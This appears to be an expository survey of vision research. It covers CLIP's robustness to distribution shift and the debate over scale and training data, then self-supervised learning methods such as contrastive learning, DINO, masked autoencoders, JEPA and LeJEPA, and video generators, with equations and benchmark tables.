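In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which scored far above the line on several tests. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which output lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking an image's own caption out of 32,768 text snippets. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list becomes more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of the other snippets.

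Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training. To sort pictures of dogs and cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the text whose list of numbers is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has received no labelled examples for the task.

The largest CLIP model scored about 76% on ImageNet in this way. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled images scores about 77%. The paper also gives results on shifted tests, and on most of these the two models' scores are far apart despite being almost equal on ImageNet.

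| Test images | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 77% | 76% |
| New photographs gathered by the same procedure (ImageNetV2) | 66% | 70% |
| Sketches | 28% | 60% |
| Renditions, such as paintings and toys | 40% | 89% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 37% | 72% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified (ImageNet-A) | 4% | 77% |

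The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. But the sketches, renditions and household objects were not selected this way, and CLIP led by more than 30 points on each.

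OpenAI suggests that earlier networks "cheat", like a student who revises only from past exam papers. To test this, its researchers kept CLIP's representation and fitted a simple classifier on top, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost ten points, but average accuracy over seven shifted tests did not improve. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a related effect, in which further training on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, though still more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks. Some of the older networks' weakness therefore seems to come from specialising in one collection of images.

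CLIP probably owes its robustness to its broad training data rather than to the captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) applied CLIP's method to ImageNet images with their original captions, and the resulting models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was mostly confined to natural shifts, such as sketches and new photographs, and that on other kinds of shift it was generally no more robust than comparable standard networks. OpenAI acknowledged that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover. For example, CLIP was good at reading printed text but read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

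### Noise and texture in larger models

In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues repeated their comparison of networks with people, using 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images. Ninety people completed more than 85,000 trials. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) summarises the results. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy overall, and two exceeded it. Most of the older designs, when trained only on ImageNet, still did much worse than people.

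This largely reversed the 2018 finding that noise reduced networks to guessing. Network design and training method made little consistent difference, which again suggests that the data made the difference. However, none of the 52 networks came close to human performance on heavily blurred images. Wichmann and Geirhos also stress that networks and people made mistakes on different images, even when their overall accuracy was similar.

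Networks' preference for texture over shape has also weakened. On images whose shape and texture conflict, ImageNet networks had shape biases of about 17% to 43%, depending on their design, compared with about 96% for people. CLIP relied more on shape than earlier networks did, though still much less than people. In 2023 Google researchers described a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on about four billion images. One version had a shape bias of 87%.

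This doesn't show that size alone weakened the preference for texture, because the model also had far more training data than the ImageNet networks. Training on distorted images or against adversarial attacks has given some smaller networks a stronger shape bias.

### New distortions for web-trained models

Li and colleagues doubted the older corruption tests, so in 2025 they built a replacement called LAION-C, named after LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. They designed its six distortions to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small tiles, and another imposes a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares. The other four use vertical lines, geometric shapes, stickers and glitches like those on a faulty screen.

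Li and colleagues tested both models and people in a laboratory on the distorted images. The test was hard for many current models, including the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In 2018, by contrast, training networks on a handful of distortions barely improved their performance on a distortion left out of training.

If the six distortions really are new to these models, this is some of the best evidence that broad training produces skills that extend beyond the training data. Few web images probably look like a LAION-C mosaic. But the training data may include images similar enough to help, such as photographs taken through a fence or covered with stickers, and this is hard to rule out in a collection of billions of images.

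### More variety from the same amount of data

Most of these comparisons involve finished models that differ in several ways at once. A team at Harvard, MIT and Fujitsu isolated the effect of variety in the training data in experiments published in 2022. They tested, for example, whether a network trained only on front views of one car model and side views of another can recognise the first car from the side.

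For each of their main collections, the researchers drew up a grid with one row per object and one column per viewpoint. In a collection of photographs of toy vehicles, six kinds of vehicle and six directions gave 36 combinations. They set aside one combination from each row and each column for testing, so the network saw every object and every viewpoint during training, but never the test combinations. They then trained separate networks on different shares of the remaining combinations, keeping the total number of images the same, so a network that saw more combinations saw fewer images of each.

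Accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially when the training data included more combinations. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat, presumably because the task was more varied and each part of it had fewer examples. The pattern held for toy vehicles, for computer-drawn cars in street scenes, and for handwritten digits that varied in position or size. The researchers also checked that the improvement was not simply due to the training viewpoints being closer to the test viewpoints.

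They think that specialised neurons explain the result. A neuron here is one unit of the network, and its activity is the number it outputs. A neuron is selective if it responds strongly to one object and weakly to the others, and invariant if its response to that object stays the same from every viewpoint. For a neuron that prefers one object, the researchers calculate

*S* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

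*I* = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Γ = √(*S* × *I*)

where *a* is the neuron's average activity for its preferred object, *b* is its average for the other objects, and "highest" and "lowest" refer to its activity for the preferred object across viewpoints. All activities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 for its preferred car and 0.2 for the others, and its activity for that car ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. Then *S* is 0.6, *I* is 0.8, and Γ, the specialisation score, is about 0.69. Other neurons specialise in a viewpoint and ignore the object, and the same formulas apply to them with the roles exchanged.

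A neuron that responds to a car from any angle should also respond to it from an angle missing from the training data. As the training combinations became more varied, specialisation scores and accuracy on unseen combinations both rose. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since greater variety could have caused both increases independently.

The design of the network also mattered. Two separate networks, one to identify the object and one to identify the viewpoint, did far better on unseen combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. Doubling the number of neurons in each layer of the shared network did not close the gap. The experiments therefore support the case for varied data, but they give less support to the view that size makes design unimportant.

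### Are the tests still unfamiliar?

The main objection to the case for scale is that a web-sized collection may already contain the patterns in the tests. The web has plenty of sketches, tattoos and pictures of toys, so these may not be out of distribution for CLIP. The mathematical model of Miller and colleagues doesn't help decide this, because in it a classifier can rise above the line whenever the training data carry information about the shift, whether as a general regularity or as near copies of the test images.

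The distinction hardly matters to someone searching a collection of drawings, who needs a model that recognises drawings, whether or not it has seen similar ones before. But it is very important for rare combinations, such as Yuille and Liu's example of a baby in the road. If they are right that no dataset can include all such cases, a model will be safe only if what it learns from common scenes also applies to them.

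The evidence is mixed. CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits suggests that what the training data covers is important, while the best models' results on LAION-C suggest that broad training also helps with patterns the data probably lacked. Comparing more finished models is unlikely to settle the question, because they differ in size and training method as well as in data. Researchers need to remove the images that resemble a test from the training data, train the same model again and measure how much its accuracy falls.

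## Why it is hard to learn vision without labels

The argument over scale is mostly about how much data a network receives. Other researchers are more concerned with the learning signal, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They think labels are too scarce and too crude to provide a good one, and that the main obstacle in vision is the lack of a good way to learn from images and video alone.

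### The case for learning without labels

A label contains far less information than the image it describes. Choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes conveys at most about 10 bits, while the image consists of 150,528 numbers. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, conclude that most of what a network learns must come from the data itself. Training a classifier does not reward keeping information that doesn't help predict the label. If the labels always refer to the object in front, for example, the representation may leave out the background. Training on labels also makes it easy for a network to learn shortcuts. Graves and Clancy thought detailed captions might help but would be laborious to write. OpenAI later avoided that work for CLIP by using text already on the web.

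Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra also argue in Meta's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that nobody can label everything in the world, and that small children can recognise cows after seeing only a few drawings of them. They think children can do this because they have already learned a great deal by watching. Yamins (2025) adds in the lecture slides *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System* that no animal receives millions of labels while it learns to see. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports that two-month-old babies' brains already respond differently to different categories of object. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* that most of the changes they saw in the visual cortex of mice trained on a task also occurred in mice that saw the same images without any reward.

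Text models are the main reason for optimism about learning without labels. A language model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming words, and the text itself supplies the answers. To fill the gaps in "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", a model has to learn that lions chase antelope there, while cats chase mice in kitchens. GPT-3 learned this way, from text alone, and could then do new tasks given a few examples in its prompt. The obvious next step is to hide part of an image or video and train a network to predict it.

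David Fouhey, a contributor to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, thinks labels are a less serious bottleneck than some researchers do. He agrees that current systems need too much supervision, but dislikes the usual comparison with toddlers. More vision problems have turned out to be solvable with data than researchers expected, and some needed surprisingly little data.

### Pixels are not words

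Words have meanings and combine into phrases and sentences. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so they start from a system of symbols that people created. Zhuang Liu, another contributor to the white paper, points out that vision has no equivalent. A brown pixel could belong to a dog, a table or a shadow. Many networks divide an image into square patches, but only for convenience, and the edge of a patch may cut through an eye. Older vision systems learned to draw boxes around objects, but a box can express far less than a sentence.

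The right level of detail also depends on the task. A driver only needs to know that there is a tree beside the road, while a botanist may need to see the edges of its leaves. A network that learns from raw video has to work out for itself what to keep and what to discard. Zhuang Liu guesses, without a calculation, that some visual abilities may therefore need 1,000 or even 10,000 times more effective computing and data processing than language pretraining. Liu still expects useful visual units to emerge from enough varied data and would rather not design them by hand.

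Experiments give some support to the direction of this guess, though not its size. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text, images and video together. They fixed the total amount of computation and varied how they split it between a larger model and more data. The best split for vision used significantly more data than the best split for language. However, their models did not have to discover visual units from scratch, because by default the images first passed through SigLIP 2, a network already trained on images with text.

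Language can also reduce the amount of visual data a model needs. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) varied the mixture of text, image-understanding data and image-generation data in training runs of a trillion tokens. The models needed little image-generation data to come close to their best performance at generating images, provided they also trained on plenty of text and image-understanding data. How much more data vision needs than language may therefore depend on the training mixture.

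### More than one possible future

Suppose a video shows a ball balanced on a ridge, equally likely to roll left or right. Consider one pixel on the left, which will have the value 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. If a network predicts the value *p*, its average squared error is

*E*(*p*) = ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²

Predicting 0 or 1 gives an average error of 0.5, but predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, the lowest possible. The same applies to the matching pixel on the right. The best prediction is therefore a picture with a half-faded ball on each side, which never occurs in a real video. If the ball could stop in many places, the prediction would be a long smear.

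Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) describe this problem in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*. When two values are equally likely, their average minimises the squared error even if that average hardly ever occurs. Using the absolute error instead helps only partly, because a blurred prediction then scores the same as a sharp one. For the ball, the average absolute error is ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p*, which is 0.5 for every *p* from 0 to 1.

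Mathieu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next frame of a video from the previous four. In the moving parts of the test videos, the network that minimised squared error scored 27.6 decibels for similarity to the true frame, while simply repeating the last frame scored 28.6. The blur produced by averaging possible frames can't fully explain this result, because the score is itself based on squared error, and a perfect average would do well on it. The network must also have estimated the average badly. Scores improved when the researchers added a second network that learned to distinguish predictions from real frames, since such a network can easily detect blur.

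A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "the ball rolled to the", it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, without having to output something halfway between them. LeCun and Misra argue that nobody can do the same for video, because there are too many possible frames to list. Even a small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible frames is more than 362,000 digits long.

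Language models cannot list every possible paragraph either, so they predict one token at a time. A network can treat an image the same way, predicting each pixel value from the earlier ones by assigning a probability to each of the 256 possible levels. But one small frame then requires 150,528 predictions, many of them about details that hardly matter.

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". This is out of date as a claim about producing convincing video, since today's video generators produce one possible future at a time instead of an average of them all. Their success doesn't establish whether generative prediction is also the best way to learn a representation.

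### Large differences that hardly matter

Even when there is only one possible answer, pixel error can be a poor guide to what is important in an image. Suppose a network reconstructs a photograph of a bird and gets the sky's brightness wrong by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 25,000 pixels. This adds 25,000 × 0.1² = 250 to the squared error. If it also gets the beak wrong by 0.5 across 100 pixels, that adds 100 × 0.5² = 25. Training will therefore do more to correct the sky, although the beak is more useful for identifying the species.

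In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested how general this problem is. They used principal component analysis, which breaks a collection of images into patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce any of the images. It ranks the patterns by how much of the variation in pixel values each accounts for. In photographs, the top patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and finer detail ranks lower.

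The researchers made two versions of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. One kept only the top patterns, which accounted for 90% of the variation, and the other kept only the bottom patterns, which accounted for 20%. (The two sets overlapped, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) A small classifier trained on each version and tested on new images filtered in the same way reached 45% accuracy with the top patterns and 55% with the bottom ones. The bottom patterns also gave higher accuracy at other cut-off points and on other collections, except where the images had no background.

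The top patterns are still useful, since random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun also studied autoencoders, which compress an image into a representation and then try to rebuild the image from it. They found that an autoencoder learns the top patterns first and the bottom ones, which are the most useful for recognising objects, exponentially more slowly. Its reconstructions can therefore look good long before its representation is much use for recognition.

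A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful representation, even at the end of training. In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and gave one of each pair an extra training signal from the labels. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the accuracy of a classifier using their representations ranged from 50% to almost 90%. So a network can learn to reconstruct images and recognise objects at the same time, but reducing reconstruction error alone doesn't ensure that it learns to do both.

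Changing the reconstruction task can make it more useful for recognition. In a simplified mathematical model, Balestriero and LeCun showed that hiding patches of the image can help, though the best patch size depended on the image collection. Hiding larger patches did harm when the images had no backgrounds. They also proved that adding Gaussian noise to the pixels makes no difference in this model.

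### Collapse

Another option is joint-embedding prediction, which trains a network to predict the representation of a hidden part or other view of the data, not its pixels. The network can then leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. In the simplest version, a network *f* receives two altered copies of the same photograph, *x* and *y*, and training tries to make their representations as similar as possible by minimising

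*L* = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖²

But if the network gives every image the same representation, *c*, then *L* = ‖*c* − *c*‖² = 0. This is the lowest possible error, even though the representation contains no information about the image. Researchers call this failure collapse.

Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem, because the network cannot change the pixels it has to predict. If it outputs the same picture every time, it will usually be wrong. In joint-embedding prediction, the network also produces the targets, so it can make the task trivial by producing the same target every time. Partial collapse is possible too. A network that represented only whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors would have almost no error, but its representation would be useless for telling a cat from a dog.

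One remedy is contrastive learning, which also pushes the representations of different photographs apart. This penalises a constant representation, but LeCun and Misra warn that it is inefficient, because images can differ in so many ways that no practical set of pairs could cover them all. Yamins points out that the method also separates images of the same kind, such as photographs of two different dogs, although a useful representation would probably put them close together. Other methods prevent collapse without pushing pairs apart, but they also need more than the instruction to make two representations match.

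### Someone has to choose what to ignore

Even without collapse, the network will learn to ignore whatever differs between the two copies of a photograph. Engineers usually make the copies by cropping the image at random and changing its colours, and these choices rest on assumptions about what matters. Changing the colours teaches the network to ignore colour. This helps it recognise cars, which come in many colours, but not tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Cropping relies on different parts of a photograph showing the same thing, which is often true of a picture of one dog but less often of a busy street.

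A method that needs no labels may still depend on people's knowledge of what the labels would be. This kind of training involves many choices, and Meta's *The self-supervised learning cookbook* (2023) compares it to cooking a gourmet meal. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* calls blurring and recolouring images "artificial", and notes that animals learn from how things change over time. A network can do something similar by treating neighbouring video frames as two views of the same scene. This is more natural, but it still assumes that the network should keep whatever changes slowly.

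### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, no method can learn disentangled representations without labels or built-in assumptions. In these representations, each number stands for one independent property, such as an object's size, position or colour. Many researchers had hoped to find the important properties of a scene this way.

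A case with two properties shows why. Suppose a program draws images of a shape whose size is *z*₁ and whose brightness is *z*₂, on scales where 0 is average. The program picks the two values independently, each from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees to get two new quantities:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

*u*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

Each of these also follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Their covariance is (Var *z*₁ − Var *z*₂)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are also independent. A second program could therefore pick *u*₁ and *u*₂ at random, work out the size and brightness from them, and draw the same images with the same frequencies. A representation with one number for size and one for brightness is disentangled if those are the true properties, but if the true properties are *u*₁ and *u*₂, it mixes them up. We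 can't tell from the images which pair is right, however many we have.

The theorem extends this to two or more independent properties, and to distributions that change when rotated, such as uniform ones. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the properties completely without changing the distribution of the images.

Locatello and colleagues stress that, in practice, assumptions about the model and the data may still be enough to pick out the right properties without labels. For example, suppose the learner knows that two images show shapes of the same size but different brightness. Only one number changes between them if the representation uses size and brightness, but both change if it uses *u*₁ and *u*₂. Altered copies of a photograph provide this kind of information, because engineers know which properties they have changed. A mixed representation can also be useful. In the example,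 *u*₁ and *u*₂ contain all the information about size and brightness, and a few labelled images would be enough to recover both.

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods worked anyway. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images, such as computer-drawn shapes and cars. They tried each method at six settings and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine things like the network's starting parameters. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a later summary, reports that they calculated over 150,000 scores.

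On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the properties. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the lucky runs without labels, and reconstruction error was little help. When they took the setting that had worked best on one dataset and used it on another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one only 59% of the time, judged by the same measure.

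Separating the properties also didn't reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a later classifier needed, even though this had been one of the main reasons for separating them. But all six methods were variants of one kind of autoencoder, and the images were much simpler than real scenes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against those methods, but not against learning without labels in general.

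### Text is not raw data either

The comparison with language models may be unfair to vision, because people wrote the text those models learn from. A writer who describes a room might mention the broken window but not the exact shade of each floorboard. The writer has already decided what to ignore and divided the scene into things with names. Zhuang Liu calls language a compressed form of human experience. Text contains a great deal of human judgement even though nobody labelled it, so language models don't show that prediction works on raw data without human help.

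If so, vision models could borrow this structure from text, as CLIP did. Tong and colleagues found that their models needed images paired with text to answer questions about pictures, and that adding uncaptioned video to ordinary text was not enough. But this test favours models that have learned to connect images with words, so it is weak evidence that vision itself depends on language. Infants can see long before they can talk, although evolution may have given them some of the structure that text gives a model.

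Text also leaves a lot out. In the white paper, Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu give as examples how a particular stroller folds and how dough responds to a rolling pin. People rarely describe such things, so a model that relies on text to decide what matters may learn little about them. A video shows them whether or not anyone has described them, which is why many researchers still want a way for models to learn directly from images.

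## Two answers: predict the pixels or predict a representation

Training a network on images or video without labels requires choosing what it should predict. A method that predicts pixels needs a way to avoid blurred averages of the possible answers. Predicting representations instead requires a way to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same representation. Yann LeCun has argued for years that networks should predict representations, while Robert Geirhos expects models that generate video to become the general-purpose systems of machine vision. Both approaches have now produced large systems that work.

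### Finding the matching copy

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by setting the network a multiple-choice test. Engineers take *N* photographs and make two altered copies of each, which gives 2*N* images. The network turns each image *i* into a representation *v*<sub>*i*</sub>. If image *j* is the other copy of the same photograph, the error for image *i*, as *Stochastic Contrastive Learning* (2021) writes it, is

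*L* = −log [ exp(sim(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, *v*<sub>*j*</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> exp(sim(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, *v*<sub>*k*</sub>)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point the same way. The "temperature" τ exaggerates differences when it is small. The fraction is the probability the network gives the right partner among the 2*N* − 1 other images. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced this kind of error under the name InfoNCE. CLIP is trained similarly, but with captions as the candidates.

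If the network gave every image the same representation, each candidate would get the same probability. With 128 photographs, the error would be log 255, or about 5.5, while a network that reliably finds the partner has an error close to 0, so training discourages this collapse. But picking one of 255 candidates takes only about 8 bits of information, so a small batch doesn't require the representation to contain much.

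### A teacher with no labels

DINO, which *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced, needs no wrong answers. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Each outputs *K* scores for an image, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The *K* outputs are not classes that anybody has defined. Training minimises

*L* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>teacher</sub>(*x*)<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*<sub>student</sub>(*x*′)<sub>*i*</sub>

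where *x* and *x*′ are different views of one photograph. For a given teacher output, the error is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities. In the standard set-up, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, the teacher receives two large crops of the photograph, and the student receives those and eight small ones. From a crop of a dog's ear, the student may have to predict the teacher's output for most of the dog.

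Training directly adjusts only the student, and the teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's. This alone does not rule out collapse, and *Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Joint SAR-optical Representation Learning* (2022) describes two further safeguards. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops one output from scoring highest for every image. Centring alone would push the teacher towards giving all outputs the same probability, which is just as uninformative. Sharpening counters this with a low temperature. Scores of 0.1 and 0 give probabilities of 52% and 48% at a temperature of 1, but 92% and 8% at a temperature of 0.04.

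### Filling in what is hidden

Masked autoencoders predict pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into patches and hid a random 75% of them. If an image has 196 patches, the main network, the encoder, receives only 49. A small second network, the decoder, then predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The error is the average squared difference over the set *M* of hidden patches:

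*L* = (1/|*M*|) Σ<sub>*p*∈*M*</sub> ‖*x̂*<sub>*p*</sub> − *x*<sub>*p*</sub>‖²

The true pixels *x*<sub>*p*</sub> are fixed, so the encoder cannot collapse. The predictions *x̂*<sub>*p*</sub> are blurred, but engineers discard the decoder after training and keep the encoder. Hiding so much of the image stops the network from filling each gap by extending the colours next to it. After further training with labels, the largest model reached 87.8% on ImageNet, the best result at the time for a method that used no other data.

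Joint-embedding prediction hides patches too, but the network predicts their representations. Researchers call such a network a JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. The video version that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) present in *V-JEPA 2* minimises

*L* = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖<sub>1</sub>

where *y* is a video, *x* is the same video with patches missing, *E* is the encoder, Δ marks the positions of the missing patches, and *P* is a predictor network. The double bars with the 1 add up the absolute differences, here for the hidden patches only. *Ē* is a slow-moving average of *E*, like DINO's teacher. The "stop-gradient", sg, prevents training from changing *Ē* directly to make its output easier to predict. The constant answer would still have zero error, but in practice these two measures keep training away from it. The predictor still makes a single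 guess, so it has the same reason to average as a pixel predictor. It avoids the problem only if the encoder leaves unpredictable details out of the targets.

Video generators use diffusion, which learns to remove noise. Engineers usually compress the video first, with a separate network that stays fixed. In one common version, they mix the compressed video *x*<sub>0</sub> with random noise ε, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

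*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − *t*)*x*<sub>0</sub> + *t*ε

*L* = ‖*u*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *t*, *c*) − (ε − *x*<sub>0</sub>)‖²

The network *u* receives the noisy video, the proportion of noise and a text description *c*, and predicts the difference between the noise and the video. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small part of the predicted difference, often in about 50 steps.

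The error is again squared, so the first prediction points towards a blurred average of all the videos that fit the description. But the model takes only a small step in that direction. Suppose a ball could roll left or right. The random starting noise will resemble one outcome slightly more, and as the model removes the noise, the partly formed video increasingly rules out the other. The later predictions then average over almost identical videos, so the result is sharp. Collapse isn't a danger, because the targets come from the data.

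### The case for leaving details out

LeCun wants networks to learn what is predictable in a video, such as the path of a ball, and to ignore details such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Assran, LeCun and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on its output.

V-JEPA 2 did best on tasks that depend on movement. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of clips of people handling objects, it reached 77.3% accuracy, while the best of three leading image models, tested the same way, reached 55.4%. On ImageNet it scored 85.1%, against 88.0% for SigLIP 2, which was trained on captioned images. The models had different training data, so the scores compare finished systems rather than ways of learning.

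The researchers also used the encoder to control a robot arm. They trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of such arms, together with a record of how each arm moved, but with no indication of the task or whether it succeeded. Given the current frame and a possible movement, this predictor outputs the representation of the next frame. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, encodes it as *z*<sub>goal</sub>, and looks for the movement *a* that minimises

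‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*<sub>goal</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>

where *z* is the representation of the current frame and *s* is the position of the arm. It tries hundreds of random movements, draws new ones close to the best of them, and repeats this ten times. Then it performs the movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to predict the results of movements. The table gives success rates over ten trials in one laboratory that did not appear in the robot videos.

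| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Planning one movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. That supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is a wasteful way to plan. The success rates are weaker evidence because there were few trials. Also, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so a better adaptation might do much better. For the longer tasks, V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of two intermediate steps to help it.

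### A simpler guard against collapse

Moving averages and stop-gradients work, but little theory explains why, and they need careful tuning. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for such remedies to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They start instead by asking how representations should be distributed when their later uses are unknown. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, so that the points form a round cloud.

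For example, suppose a representation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances λ₁ and λ₂, and someone later fits a linear formula that predicts a new property from them. The uncertainty in the two fitted weights is proportional to 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. If the variances are 1 and 1, this sum is 2. If they are 1.8 and 0.2, the total variance is the same but the sum is about 5.6, because the second number varies too little for its effect to show clearly. Balestriero and LeCun prove that equal variances minimise this uncertainty for a given total variance, and that the Gaussian shape minimises one kind of error for certain non-linear methods.

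LeJEPA's training error has two parts:

*L* = (1 − λ)*A* + λ*R*

*A* is the average squared distance between the representation of each view and the mean for its photograph, so it pulls views of the same photograph together. *R*, called SIGReg, draws random directions, projects all the representations in a batch onto each one, and measures how far the resulting numbers are from a standard normal distribution. If the projections are standard normal in every direction, the representations must follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. A collapsed network would map every image to the same point, so all the projections onto a given direction would be equal and *R* would be large. The method needs no teacher and takes about 50 lines of code. A large model trained on ImageNet without labels reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on top.

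A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg misses partial collapse. They constructed batches of 256 representations, each with 64 numbers, that varied in only 32 dimensions. SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic. Larger batches helped, but adding more random directions didn't, because sampling error in such small batches hides the difference in variance between directions. In real training, too, LeJEPA's representations had far fewer effective dimensions than the target requires.

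They also think an isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target, because in it the length of a representation is independent of its direction. If all views of photograph *i* have length ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, and *D*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how much their directions disagree, then *A* is proportional to Σ ρ<sub>*i*</sub>²*D*<sub>*i*</sub>. For example, if two photographs have disagreements of 1 and 4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2, the sum is 8 when the more ambiguous photograph has the shorter length and 17 when it has the longer one. Minimising *A* therefore favours short representations for ambiguous images, which often lie between two classes, while *R* works against this.

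The proposed replacement, PolarReg, keeps the Gaussian's distributions of lengths and angles but lets length and angle depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. This is consistent with the original proof, which concerns the worst possible later task. Real tasks have structure, and a representation that reflects it can do better.

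### The case for generating everything

Geirhos sees having to generate every detail as an advantage, because a harder task leaves less room for shortcuts. In his part of the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, he favours video because it includes still images as a special case.

A network that has to generate the whole scene can't use shortcuts that ignore most of the picture, but the correlations in the data remain. If most cows in the training videos stand on grass, a generator, like a classifier, will make fewer errors by associating cows with grass.

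Geirhos and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested his view on Veo 3, Google's video generator for making films, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while the objects faded away. They tried 62 tasks informally, with twelve attempts at each, and measured seven tasks more carefully.

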